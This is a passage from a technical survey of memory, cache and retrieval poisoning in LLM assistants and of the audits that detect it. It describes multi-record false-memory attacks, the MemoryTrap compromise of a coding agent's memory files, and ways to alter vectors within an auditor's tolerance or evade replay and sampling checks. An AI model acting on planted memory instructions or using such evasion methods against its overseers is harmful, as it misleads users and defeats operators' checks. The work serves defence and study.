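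The researchers also tried the attack by hand on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The attempts reused attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so they show that the results carry over to real products, but the success rates overstate how often a new attack would work. They also tested only whether the products stored the memory.

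Instructing the assistant not to form memories from outside documents helped, but not reliably. The most carefully optimised instructions cut the share of false memories written to 6.2% or less for every model. When the attacker adapted the document to those instructions, Kimi K2.6 again wrote 64.6% of the false memories about answers.

### Records that are harmful only together

Checking each new memory can catch a harmful record only if the record looks harmful when the assistant writes it. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds, using 1,227 cases of three kinds. In the first, a single record is openly false. In the second, the attacker spreads the harm over several records. For example, the attacker might plant one record that a company has two servers for new software, another that the newer server is faster, and a third with the newer server's address.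 Each record is plausible, but an agent that retrieves all three may send the company's software to a server that the attacker owns. In the third kind, a single record contains an instruction that applies only in a particular situation, such as copying the month-end financial report to an outside address.

The table gives the share of cases in which the agent behaved as the attacker wanted, averaged over ten models. The check tests each new record for consistency before it is stored.

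| Kind of attack | No defence | Check before storing |
|---|---|---|
| One openly false record | 45% | 5% |
| Several records that combine | 52% | 23% |
| One record that waits for a situation | 77% | 28% |

The check stopped about nine tenths of the attacks with openly false records, but only a little over half of those with several records. To confirm that these records acted in combination, Gao and colleagues removed them from the agent's prompt singly and in pairs. If $\Delta_i$ is how much the agent's response changes without record $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is how much it changes without both $i$ and $j$, the interaction is

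$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

Suppose the agent makes the mistake only when it has both records. Removing either record or both then corrects the mistake completely, a change of 1 in each case, so the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each record contributed separately, the interaction would be 0. The measured average was 0.18, so the records did interact, but much less strongly than in this example.

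An attack that uses several records works only if the agent retrieves all of them at once. With defences applied when records are written, 39% of these attacks got their records into memory but failed because the agent did not retrieve the full set. When the agent did retrieve the full set, 84% succeeded. A defence that favours reliable sources during retrieval cut the success rate of these attacks from 52% to 17%, but it hardly affected attacks triggered by a particular situation, which still succeeded in 72% of cases.

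A person who reads a record of the third kind, such as an instruction to send financial reports to an unfamiliar address, might find it suspicious even if an automatic check finds nothing inconsistent. Users who read their stored memories may catch some attacks that the check misses, although few are likely to read them often.

Automatic trust scores can reject harmless records and accept malicious ones. Sunil and colleagues had a model help rate new records before storing them. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 records it considered, including harmless ones, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records and gave each a perfect score, but 54 of them were malicious. Gao and colleagues got better results by combining checks when records are written with a preference for reliable sources at retrieval. This reduced success rates to 4%, 12% and 14%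 for the three kinds of attack, and accuracy on clean tasks fell by less than one percentage point.

### Memory poisoning outside the laboratory

Researchers at Cisco found a way to take over the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The attack, later named MemoryTrap, starts when a user asks Claude Code to set up a software project from an untrusted source and agrees to install its packages. One package runs a script that overwrites the agent's memory files for every project on the computer. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, so the model treated them as high-authority instructions. The script also changed the user's settings so that the memory feature would switch back on.

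In one demonstration, the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to store a secret key for an outside service. It recommended putting the key directly in the source code, where anyone with access to the code could read it, and gave no warning. The memory files are always loaded, but this advice would appear only when a programmer raised the subject. Cisco did not measure how the agent behaved otherwise, so this is evidence of a lasting compromise, not of a dormant backdoor. The attacker must already be able to run a program on the user's computer, but changing the memory gives them lasting influence over the agent's advice, even in projects unrelated to the malicious package.

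Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. It also told Cisco that it treats the computer's user, and any script running as that user, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a member of the Cisco team called the change the right fix for this route, but asked how many other tools still use stored memories without checking them. Idan Habler, one of the researchers, warned in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that a poisoned record can also reach other users and agents that share the memory. The published demonstration covers one user's projects and sessions.

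Ordinary companies have also tried to influence assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reported on web links, often behind a button offering an AI summary, that open the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains instructions to write the summary and to remember the company as a trusted source, sometimes for a particular subject such as finance. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies, in fields that included health and legal services. Free tools for making these links are available online.

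All the companies were real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. Microsoft counted attempts and gave no success rate. It reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. When a prompt does work, the record it leaves can resemble the travel example, because it affects later answers mainly when the user asks about the company's field.

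Neither case involved criminals, since Cisco's attack was a demonstration by researchers and Microsoft's findings concern marketing. Criminal attacks could be hard to notice, though. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, who warns that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation that does not involve the attacker. Someone who gets bad advice in June would have little reason to connect it with a web page the assistant summarised in May.

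## Audits that compare stored state with a reference

An operator can find altered state without knowing the backdoor's trigger by comparing the state with a trusted reference. The reference can be an earlier fingerprint, a freshly computed value, a trusted version of the component, or a record of where the state came from. Each comparison misses alterations that another would catch.

### Hashes and signatures

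In the simplest audit, the operator hashes the stored item again and compares the result with an earlier hash. Changing even one bit of the item gives a different hash. An intruder who can overwrite both the item and its earlier hash can defeat this check, so publishers sign their hashes with a private key that they keep elsewhere. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

One check before loading may be enough for a file that seldom changes, as in the verifier that Fogel and colleagues wrote for memory tables. A KV cache changes constantly, so the server has to check it while running. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) tested what happens without such a check. They used software to flip single bits in the cached values of a system prompt shared by many requests to a vLLM server. They ran 150 trials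 with Qwen3-8B for each of the 16 bit positions in a value.

At 13 of the 16 positions, a flip changed the answers to an average of 20% to 50% of the requests that shared the prompt, depending on the position, but the new answers almost always read normally. In one answer, "Hydrogen" or "Helium" became "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". Requests with a different system prompt were unaffected, and the damage did not fade over 100 further requests. An operator without a clean answer for comparison would be unlikely to notice the change.

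To catch random bit flips in cached blocks, Yamamoto and Matsuura changed vLLM to compute a SHA-256 digest of each block when the block is complete and to check it at every reuse. If the digests differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it. The check caught all 120 flips in a separate test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 ordinary requests. The server produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference that the researchers attribute to measurement noise. A random flip is not a backdoor, because nobody chooses the new answer, but the check also works against someone who overwrites a cached block on purpose.

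The overhead is probably higher on most servers than in the test, which handled one request at a time on a machine whose processor and graphics chip share memory. With a separate graphics card, the server would have to copy each block to the processor for hashing. A block of 16 tokens takes up 2.25 MiB, so each request with a 2,000-token system prompt would copy 125 blocks, or about 281 MiB. Someone could also alter a block in the short gap between the server verifying it and the model reading it. When the researchers reported the problem in April 2026, vLLM's maintainers declined the patch because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments. Nobody has yet flipped a chosen bit in a shared prefix block on real hardware.

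A matching hash shows that stored state has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that the state was harmless then. In HijackKV, the server computes the poisoned cache from the attacker's text, so it would record a valid hash of poisoned state. A false memory that the assistant wrote would also pass the check. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) shows that signatures have the same limit for packages that contain documents and ready-made embeddings. The signature establishes who published the package, but a dishonest employee of the publisher can sign embeddings that do not match their text.

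### Recomputing a sample

The operator can find vectors that were wrong from the start by embedding the documents again and comparing the results with the index. This requires the original text, a trusted copy of the retriever and the same settings, such as the length at which the software truncates documents.

How long the audit takes depends mostly on the retriever. On a laptop's graphics chip, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis embedded 57,638 documents in 106 seconds with a small model, but needed 462 seconds to embed 5,000 documents with a larger one. At those speeds, an index of 2.7 million documents, the size used in *PoisonedRAG*, would take about 80 minutes with the small model and almost three days with the larger one. Data-centre hardware would be much faster, but an operator with a very large index may still prefer to check a sample.

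If the operator checks a randomly chosen share $f$ of the index, and $m$ of its vectors are altered, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

$$P = 1-(1-f)^m$$

because each altered vector escapes with probability $1-f$.

| Altered vectors | 1% of index checked | 10% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65.1% | 97.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

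Sampling therefore works well against attacks that alter many vectors. The Black-Hole attack adds vectors equal to 1% of the index, so a random check of about 300 vectors has a 95% chance of finding at least one planted vector, however large the index is. If an attacker altered ten vectors among 2.7 million, the operator would have to check 26% of the index, or about 700,000 vectors, for the same chance.

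An operator could improve these odds by checking a different 1% of the index each day, which covers all of it in 100 days. The operator could also re-embed just the chunks that each search returns, since an altered vector does most of its harm by reaching the results. With five results per question, embedding five chunks before the model answers adds some delay but would catch a mismatched vector the first time it appeared. This check would miss a vector altered to keep a useful document out of the results.

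Re-embedding finds vectors that do not match their text. It would not detect the planted documents in *PoisonedRAG*, *BadRAG* or *Phantom*, because the retriever correctly computed their vectors from malicious or misleading text.

An auditor can rebuild a KV cache too, by running the model on the text again. With exact-prefix reuse, the rebuilt keys and values should match the stored ones apart from small rounding differences. The comparison is harder with position-independent reuse. The text before a chunk can change its keys and values considerably, so comparing each reused chunk with its state in the current prompt would flag many harmless chunks. If the operator configures the server to encode every chunk alone, the auditor can do the same, and any large difference is suspicious.

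Rebuilding every cache would remove the benefit of caching, and Zhang and colleagues found that recomputing a tenth of the reused entries did not stop HijackKV. A more useful audit rebuilds the whole cache for a small random sample of requests, though the poisoned state may affect other answers before the auditor finds it.

### Numerical noise and thresholds

Recomputed numbers seldom match the stored ones exactly because of rounding differences. The auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept, and an attacker can hide any change that stays within that limit.

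Feretzakis and Papaspyridis calculated how much this helps an attacker who controls the vectors. Suppose the right document lies at an angle of 40° from the question and its closest rival at 43°. If the auditor accepts any vector whose cosine with the recomputed one is at least 0.99, the attacker can turn the rival's vector by up to 8.1°. The rival then lies at 34.9° and ranks first. With a stricter limit of 0.999, the attacker can turn it by only 2.6°, which leaves it in second place at 40.4°. In general, if $\theta_{\text{right}}$ and $\theta_{\text{rival}}$ are the two angles and $\tau$ is the lowest cosine that the auditor accepts, the attacker can change the top result when

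$$\theta_{\text{rival}} - \theta_{\text{right}} < \arccos \tau$$

On a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the median difference between the two angles was only 5.2° with one retriever and 7.4° with another. The table gives the share of questions for which an attacker could put a wrong document first by altering one vector. It covers only questions for which the right document originally ranked first.

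| Lowest cosine accepted | Permitted angle | Attacker knows the exact question | Attacker knows other questions about the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 1.3%–2.2% | 0.15%–0.5% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 17%–25% | 2.3%–4.5% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 55%–75% | 10%–22% |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 92%–99.6% | 31%–62% |

A changed ranking can be harmless, because the closest competing document may be nearly a copy of the right one. It is also harder for an attacker to raise the rank of a document unrelated to the question. In a test with one such document, which stated that the requested information was unavailable, the document reached the top three results for only 2% of questions under a limit of 0.999.

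Ordinary rounding differences are much smaller than any of these limits. The largest angle between two common types of processor was 0.04°. Differences grow when the publisher and the auditor use different precision. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis had to lower the limit to about 0.90 to accept nearly all honest vectors from a model running in 8-bit arithmetic. With that limit, the unrelated document reached the top three for 94% of questions, and the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 39%.

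Many vector databases also compress their vectors, which can change their direction by tens of degrees. One method, product quantisation, splits each vector into parts and replaces each part with the number of the closest entry in a codebook. The researchers altered vectors in a product-quantised index for 60 target questions. Every altered vector passed a comparison loose enough to accept all the unaltered ones, and the attacker's document ranked first for 25% of the questions.

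Their solution is for the auditor to embed the text, compress the result with a trusted codebook and check whether the codes match the stored ones. This works because compression removes most of the rounding noise. If the auditor's own value lies almost midway between two codes, the check accepts either, but the auditor then overwrites the stored code so that the attacker cannot choose between them. The check accepted every honest vector in the researchers' samples on three types of machine and caught all 60 altered ones. An operator could also discard the supplied vectors and use freshly computed ones, which is just as safe but would not reveal that someone had tampered with the originals.

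Only some servers allow exact comparison of KV caches. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's next-token scores when it reused a cached prefix with its scores when it processed the whole prompt from scratch. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's default mode gave identical scores in 3 of 14 cases, and a special mode designed for consistent results did so in all 14. With Gemma 3 4B, the special mode gave identical scores in only 11 or 13 cases, depending on the attention software.

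Vosti, the researchers' own serving engine, matched every time. They proved that, under stated assumptions about the hardware and compiler, every reusable cache entry equals the value the engine would get by recomputing its prefix. An auditor who recomputes an entry on the same setup can therefore treat any mismatch as a fault or tampering, although the proof does not prevent an intruder from overwriting memory. Vosti is slower than vLLM's default mode. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes another approach, which avoids rounding differences by using only integers but does not yet include the step that generates text from a growing cache.

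### Replaying served answers

Other methods check a finished answer instead of the stored state used to produce it. Researchers designed most of them for customers who suspect that a provider is secretly running a cheaper model, but an operator can also use them to check its own servers. The auditor runs the prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and looks for differences. This takes much less time than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

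*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the server save a fingerprint of the model's last layer every 32 tokens. The fingerprint encodes the 128 largest numbers in 258 bytes. The auditor recomputes these numbers and counts how many differ in their exponent, which sets a number's approximate size. Honest runs had at most 28 mismatches across different chips and attention software. When the researchers secretly changed the system prompt, there were at least 67, even though some changes were only four tokens long. A threshold of 38 separated the two without error. It also detected every substituted model they tried, but they expect slight changes to a prompt or to a model's weights to be harder to detect.

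Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, need no fingerprint for their main method. A model usually picks each token partly at random, but an auditor who knows the random seed can repeat the choice. If $z_i$ is the auditor's score for token $i$, including the random part, and $t$ is the token that the server chose, the difference is

$$\delta = \max_i z_i - z_t$$

The gap is zero when both choose the same token, which happened more than 98% of the time in honest runs. A small gap suggests rounding noise, while many large gaps suggest that the server ran something else. The method needed about 300 tokens to detect a model compressed to 4 bits, and between 1,000 and 5,000 to detect a KV cache stored at lower precision. A second version compares compressed internal activations and needs far fewer tokens.

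A replay should reveal a poisoned cache entry if the auditor rebuilds the cache from the original text, because the two runs would then differ. If the auditor reuses the server's cache, both runs contain the poisoned entry and agree. *TOPLOC*'s results with altered prompts suggest that large changes to the context would be visible in a replay from the original text. However, neither *TOPLOC* nor *DiFR* planted an entry in a cache, and the lower-precision cache in *DiFR* changed every entry slightly, unlike a backdoor.

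A replay also misses planted text if the auditor copies the prompt that the server gave the model. A planted document, a false memory or a hidden instruction from a chat template is then in the prompt for both runs, and the model responds to it both times. To catch an altered template, the auditor has to rebuild the prompt from the user's message with a clean template. A poisoned document requires a different kind of audit, because the model processed it correctly.

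Replaying a sample of requests can also miss rare triggers. Suppose a trigger appears in one request in 10,000 and the operator replays 1% of requests. A million requests would include about 100 triggered ones, and the operator would have a 63% chance of replaying at least one. *DiFR*'s main method averages its scores over many tokens, so it could miss a single bad answer even if it were replayed. The auditor would need to score each answer separately, and activation fingerprints are better suited to that.

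Several methods aim to reduce the auditor's work or keep the provider's weights private. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the server commit to a record of the model's scores, about 1 KB per token, and audits random requests. *TensorCommitments* (2026) ties internal states and weights to short cryptographic commitments so an auditor doesn't have to run the whole model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also checks that a proof contains the prompt and answer of the request being audited, so a provider can't present a valid proof of a different computation. In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), protected hardware checks the attention results returned by a GPU. This comes closer to auditing the KV cache, although correct attention over a poisoned entry would presumably pass the check.

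*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) covers the most context. The provider commits to its weights and hidden prompts, and its proofs include the keys and values for each request. But at the default settings, a response can pass even if just under half of the computation is wrong. This is strict enough to catch a provider that saves money by running a smaller model, but an attacker who alters a few cache entries could stay far below the limit. One proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds to generate on a GPU, so an operator could prove only a sample of answers.

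*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, identifies model equality testing as the only method in its collection that a customer can run without the provider's cooperation. The test compares a sample of the service's answers with answers from the reference weights. It detected various changes with a median power of 77.4%, using about ten answers per prompt. It would not detect a backdoor that stays dormant on the test prompts.

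### Replacing one component

An operator can also replace one component with a trusted version, rerun the same requests and compare the results. This requires a set of realistic requests, but the two versions need not contain similar numbers, so the operator can compare an unfamiliar retriever with a completely different trusted one.

To audit a retriever, the operator embeds the collection with the second model and counts, for each question, how many of its top five documents are also in the suspect retriever's top five. Clean retrievers also disagree with each other, so the useful sign is a group of questions with much less overlap than usual. Inspecting the suspect retriever's weights is a poor substitute, because the edited retriever in *DisarmRAG* had weight statistics that matched those of clean ones.

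Logged questions from real users are good test inputs when the trigger is an ordinary word. At the rates seen in the retriever attacks, 1,000 logged questions would include about eight with the trigger for Xu, Hua and Xiao's search agent and 60 to 80 for the code assistant. The logs probably wouldn't contain a secret phrase, so finding one takes tests designed to search for triggers.

The trusted reference for compressed context is the full text. *VeriCache* (2026) compares the two during ordinary serving. The model drafts several tokens from a compressed cache, then checks them all in one pass with the full cache and keeps the draft only up to the first disagreement. The final answer is therefore the one the full cache would have given, even if someone has tampered with the compressed copy. The server still has to keep the full cache, so this doesn't help an operator who compresses contexts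 in order to discard the originals.

*LaCache* (2026) applies a similar check to services that store finished answers to past questions. When a new question matches a stored one, the model generates the first few tokens of a fresh answer, and the service compares a fingerprint of them with the one it saved earlier. It returns the stored answer only if the fingerprints match. An attacker might still get past this check with an answer that begins normally and becomes harmful later.

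Replacing components one at a time can also show where a backdoor is. Fogel and colleagues located theirs this way in a small model, and Dobre and colleagues did the same by swapping caches. The result can mislead when an attack uses two components. *TrojanRAG* needs both an altered retriever and planted documents, so replacing either one would stop it, and the operator might then leave the other in place. The comparison will also show no difference if the replacement shares the original's problem. For example, if a poisoned document gives bad advice, an assistant that reads it in full will repeat the advice just as one that reads a compressed version does.

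### Provenance records

A provenance record lists where an item came from, who or what wrote it, and which version of the model processed it. An auditor can use this record to check whether the system should be using the item, which they could not do with only a hash of its contents.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, found that missing records cause errors even without an attacker. Some companies let several servers share one cache, and the software often looks up entries by their text and the model's name but not by the active adapter, which changes the keys and values. In one test, a model using one adapter received state cached under another, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 64%. In the same way, a malicious adapter could presumably affect people who never chose it.

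The proposed fix adds five details to each cache label: the adapter, the weight precision, the weight version, the cache format and the customer's salt. Servers reuse an entry only when all five match. In the tests, this stopped every unsafe reuse and changed response times by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the normal variation between runs. The main drawback is the extra storage, because the cache needs a separate copy for each combination.

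Song, Cao and colleagues also provide a test for details missing from the label. It keeps the text fixed, changes one setting and checks whether the cached numbers change while the label stays the same. The test covers only settings that someone thinks to include. For HijackKV, the missing detail is the text before the reused passage. Adding that text to the label would stop the attack, but the server could then reuse a passage only when the same text precedes it, which is ordinary exact-prefix caching.

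In vLLM, the fix identifies an adapter by its name, so someone who replaced the adapter's file under the same name could still cause a mix-up. In SGLang, another serving engine, the fix avoids this problem by using a fingerprint of the adapter's contents. *KVGuard* (2026) tracks the state of each cache block in both engines and rejects attempts to read unwritten entries. This catches errors in cache management, but not harmful numbers in a properly written entry.

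Vector databases generally lack such records. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) examined six databases and the search library FAISS and found no built-in check of where a vector came from or whether it had changed. Wanger's remedy, VectorPin, attaches to each embedding a signed record containing a hash of the vector, a hash of the source text, the name of the embedding model and the identity of the signer. If the vector or its text later changes, it no longer matches its hash. As with any signature, this fails if an attacker steals the key or gets a malicious vector signed, so an operator who accepts vectors from outside would still need to re-embed the source text.

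A useful record for an assistant's long-term memory would name the web page or message behind each entry, the session that created it and any older entries that contributed to it. An employee who finds a false preference for a travel company could then trace it to the page she asked the assistant to summarise, and the software could find and delete everything the assistant had derived from that page. The record would make the clean-up much more complete, but it would not show that the preference was false.

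### Why trained context memories are hardest to audit

An auditor has little to compare with a trained cache, such as a Cartridge. A hash can confirm only that the cache is the one the supplier delivered. Because training is partly random, retraining on the same documents would produce different values, and nobody has measured how much untampered caches differ. Without that measurement, the auditor cannot set a threshold that separates ordinary variation from tampering.

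Replacing the cache with the full documents has a similar problem. Even an untampered cache gives some different answers from the full documents, so the auditor would have to look for differences beyond the usual ones. A dormant backdoor would produce no such differences until the trigger appeared.

Provenance helps most here, but the supplier has to record everything needed to repeat the training, including the generated conversations, and not only a source and a date. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to audit training without repeating all of it. The supplier records intermediate results during fine-tuning, and the customer recomputes selected blocks on protected hardware and compares the results with the supplier's. The method is for model training, and applying it to a cache would be new.

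Even a perfect match would show only that the supplier trained the cache on the recorded conversations. Someone would still have to check those conversations for planted examples, though they are ordinary text that a person can read or a filter can scan. An operator who has the documents can avoid this problem by training its own cache, which may well cost less than auditing a supplier's.

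## Audits that test behaviour, read activations and follow logs

Operators sometimes have no trusted reference to compare with, such as when a supplier delivers a trained cache without its training records. They can still test the whole system's behaviour, measure the model's internal activity while it answers, or go through the logs after a bad answer. These audits find a backdoor only if its trigger appears in a test or in real use.

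### Tests with the wrong trigger

A system with a backdoor gives the same answers as a clean one until it receives the trigger, so a thousand passed tests are weak evidence that a system is clean if none of them contained the trigger. Guessing a secret phrase is rarely practical. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, and a server running 1,000 tests a second would need more than 30 years to try them all. Some backdoors also respond to inputs that are close to the trigger, like the memory-table backdoor that still worked 80% of the time on the first five of its six trigger tokens, but a tester would still have to find such an input.

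Topics are much easier to guess than phrases. When Pulipaka and colleagues planted false memories, the full attack changed at most 1% of answers on unrelated topics but at least 41% on related ones. At 1%, a tester who asked one unrelated question in each of 20 sessions would have an 18% chance of seeing a changed answer (1 − 0.99²⁰), while a single related question would have at least a 41% chance of revealing one. It therefore makes sense to spread tests over many subjects an attacker might care about, such as purchases, health advice, file uploads and passwords.

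Tests of an assistant with long-term memory also need more than one session. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, sets out the timing in two equations:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Before session $t$, the system uses the user's request $x_t$ to retrieve context $c_t$ from $M_{t-1}$, the memory left by the previous session. After the session, it uses the session record $\tau_t$ to update the memory to $M_t$. A malicious tool result in session 1 therefore enters $M_1$ and cannot influence the agent through memory until session 2. The benchmark's attacker does not alter later tool results or user requests, so if a later session goes wrong, the stored memory is the likely cause.

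### Triggers that never reach the model

Even a tester who knows the trigger can get a false pass if the application removes it before the prompt reaches the model, which then answers normally. The application could remove a trigger at the start of a long conversation by keeping only the latest messages, summarising older ones or cutting the prompt to a maximum length. Software that cuts from the end is more likely to remove tool results and retrieved documents, which often come late in the prompt.

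If accidental activations are rare enough to ignore, the measured rate is roughly

$$P(\text{activation measured}) \approx P(\text{trigger delivered}) \times P(\text{activation} \mid \text{delivered})$$

A backdoor that works 90% of the time would appear to work 18% of the time if only one test in five delivered the trigger. If the backdoor never fired in 100 tests, that would normally rule out rates above about 3%, but if only 20 of those tests delivered the trigger, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

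To find out where a trigger disappeared, the operator can log each test request at four points:

| Point in the system | What to log | Likely cause if the trigger is missing here |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The request and any planted document or memory | A mistake in the test |
| After memory and retrieval | The messages, summaries, memories and documents that the software selected | The software dropped or reworded it, or never retrieved it |
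| After the chat template | The complete prompt as text | The template left out or changed part of a message |
| Just before the model runs | The final token numbers | The software cut the prompt to length |

The final tokens are the most important log entry, because the model reads them. The tester should count only the tests in which the trigger reached the model, and repeat each one without the trigger, as in the four-condition design. If the trigger is a topic, searching the log for an exact phrase can miss it, because a summary can change every word of a request and keep its subject.

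If the server also loads stored state, the log needs to identify the cache entries, adapters and compressed memories that the model used for the request, as well as the tokens. Logging the complete prompt would also reveal any hidden instruction that a backdoored template adds. Because these logs contain whatever users typed, an operator may want to keep them in full only for test requests.

A trigger can fail in testing because the software removes it before it reaches the model, yet still work in service. The same software might remove a phrase from a long conversation but keep it in a short one, so a tester should use the live system's settings and vary the length of the conversation and the position of the trigger.

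### Testing for shared caches from outside

Customers of a hosted model cannot see the provider's logs, but they can test whether the provider shares cached state between users. HijackKV and the attacks on weak cache hashes can affect another customer only if it does.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) describes a timing test. One account sends a long prompt, and a second account then sends a prompt with the same beginning. If the server reuses the first account's cache, it can skip part of the work, so the reply starts sooner. The tester repeats this many times, also times the replies to prompts that nobody has sent before, and checks whether the difference is too large to be due to chance. Running the test with two accounts from one organisation, and then with two from different organisations, shows how widely the provider shares its cache.

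The test detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of those 8 shared caches between users of different organisations. For most of the services with detected caching, a single earlier request was enough to detect it. For Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the test found sharing within an organisation but not between organisations, which matched Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation. These results are from early 2025 and providers can change their settings, so a customer who depends on the answer would need to rerun the test.

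The test can also miss a working cache. DeepSeek's response times showed no sign of caching, although the cached-token counts in its replies confirmed it. A positive result also doesn't mean that anyone could poison the cache, because sharing is much safer when the provider requires an exact prefix match. A customer could adapt the test by placing the same long passage after two different openings. If the second reply is consistently faster, the provider may be using position-independent reuse, which HijackKV requires.

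### Probes for hidden reasoning

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, can reveal an attack that doesn't show in its answers. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to tell two groups of activations apart.

Some experimental models reason in hidden vectors instead of written steps, which leaves no text to check. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) planted backdoors in such models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. The attacker controls training and changes the model's weights and the embedding of one token. On the main benchmarks, the trigger changed more than 99% of otherwise correct answers to the attacker's, and accuracy without the trigger fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

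Parekh then tested how well a defender could tell triggered inputs from clean ones in the largest model. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| What the defender has besides hidden states | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.001, 0.086 and 0.47 for three methods |
| Separate groups of clean and triggered inputs | 0.98 to 0.999 at the best reasoning step, 0.32 to 0.96 at the last |
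| A label for every training example | 1.00 |

Parekh describes the methods in the first row as failures close to chance. That is fair for the AUC of 0.47, but an AUC of 0.001 means the detector put almost every pair in the wrong order, so reversing its score would have given 0.999. A defender could not have known to do this in advance, and the reversed score might not work on another model, but the result suggests that detection without labels may be more feasible than Parekh concludes.

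The probe scored perfectly, but training it requires triggered examples, and a defender who has those has probably already found the trigger. The defender could then use the probe to monitor live traffic for that backdoor, but the experiments do not show that it would detect a different one.

Parekh also proved a detectability result. Suppose the model chooses its answer with a linear readout, which means that it gives each answer $a$ the score $W_a \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden vector, and picks the highest. Take a clean input with vector $h$ and correct answer $\hat{y}$, and a triggered input with vector $h^*$ and the attacker's answer $y^*$. The direction $v = W_{y^*} - W_{\hat{y}}$ then separates them:

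$$v \cdot h^* > 0 > v \cdot h$$

This follows from the model giving different answers. The proof requires a linear readout, at least one successful attack and at least one correct clean answer. It guarantees only that one triggered input differs from one clean input, and calculating $v$ requires knowing which answer the attacker wants. The perfect separation of whole groups is an experimental result on small models, but it is still fairly strong evidence, because the probe's score stayed at 1.00 when Parekh trained backdoors to evade it.

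Probes can also find a backdoor that a behavioural test would miss. In a weaker version of the attack, the trigger disrupted the hidden reasoning on all 200 test inputs, but the model still answered 74 of them correctly. But these backdoors were all in the model's parameters, and nobody tested whether the same probes would detect one in a stored cache or a compressed context memory.

### Activation tests for poisoned documents

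Auditors can run activation tests on retrieval without knowing the trigger, because the tests check for signs that a planted document is influencing the answer. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) recorded each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, both when the model answered correctly from genuine documents and when it gave the attacker's answer from poisoned ones.

A neural network then learned to turn each set of activations into a point, so that points from the same group lie close together. For an example $a$, another example $p$ from the same group and one from the other group, $n$, training reduces the loss

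$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(\mathrm{dist}(a,p) - \mathrm{dist}(a,n) + m,\; 0\big)$$

With a margin $m$ of 1, the loss is zero if $p$ is at distance 1 and $n$ at distance 3, but 0.5 if $n$ is at distance 1.5. *RevPRAG* gives a new answer the label of the closest of about 100 labelled examples. This takes about two milliseconds.

Across five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and three question sets, *RevPRAG* detected 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones. It did about as well when only one of the five retrieved documents was poisoned. The operator needs access to the model's activations, so most customers of hosted models can't use it. The experiments did not include triggered attacks such as *BadRAG* or *Phantom*. Tan and colleagues suggest building new training sets as new attacks appear.

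*When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) later found *RevPRAG* much less accurate, with an AUC of only 0.71 to 0.75 on three sets of questions that require several documents. One likely reason is that Tan and colleagues compared successful attacks with correct answers, whereas Ren and colleagues also included attacks that failed to change the answer, which are probably harder to classify.

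Ren and colleagues propose another method, D-SCAN, which measures how the model divides its attention between the retrieved documents. If $w_k$ is document $k$'s share of the attention, adjusted for its length, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k w_k \ln w_k$$

Five documents with equal shares of the attention give an entropy of 1.61. If one document receives 80% and the others 5% each, the entropy falls to 0.78. Poisoned documents tended to attract a large share of the attention, so low entropy is suspicious. D-SCAN combines the entropy with related measurements in a linear classifier, which reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.93 using ten generated answers per question. With one answer, as in ordinary serving, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.88.

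D-SCAN can also detect a planted document that the model read but did not follow, so the operator can remove it before it does harm. Its main weakness may be false alarms on questions that one genuine document answers fully. When an employee asks about unused leave, for example, the model should concentrate on the leave policy, and D-SCAN could mistake this for an attack. The experiments did not test this case, because they used only questions that need several documents, with poisoned text from *PoisonedRAG*.

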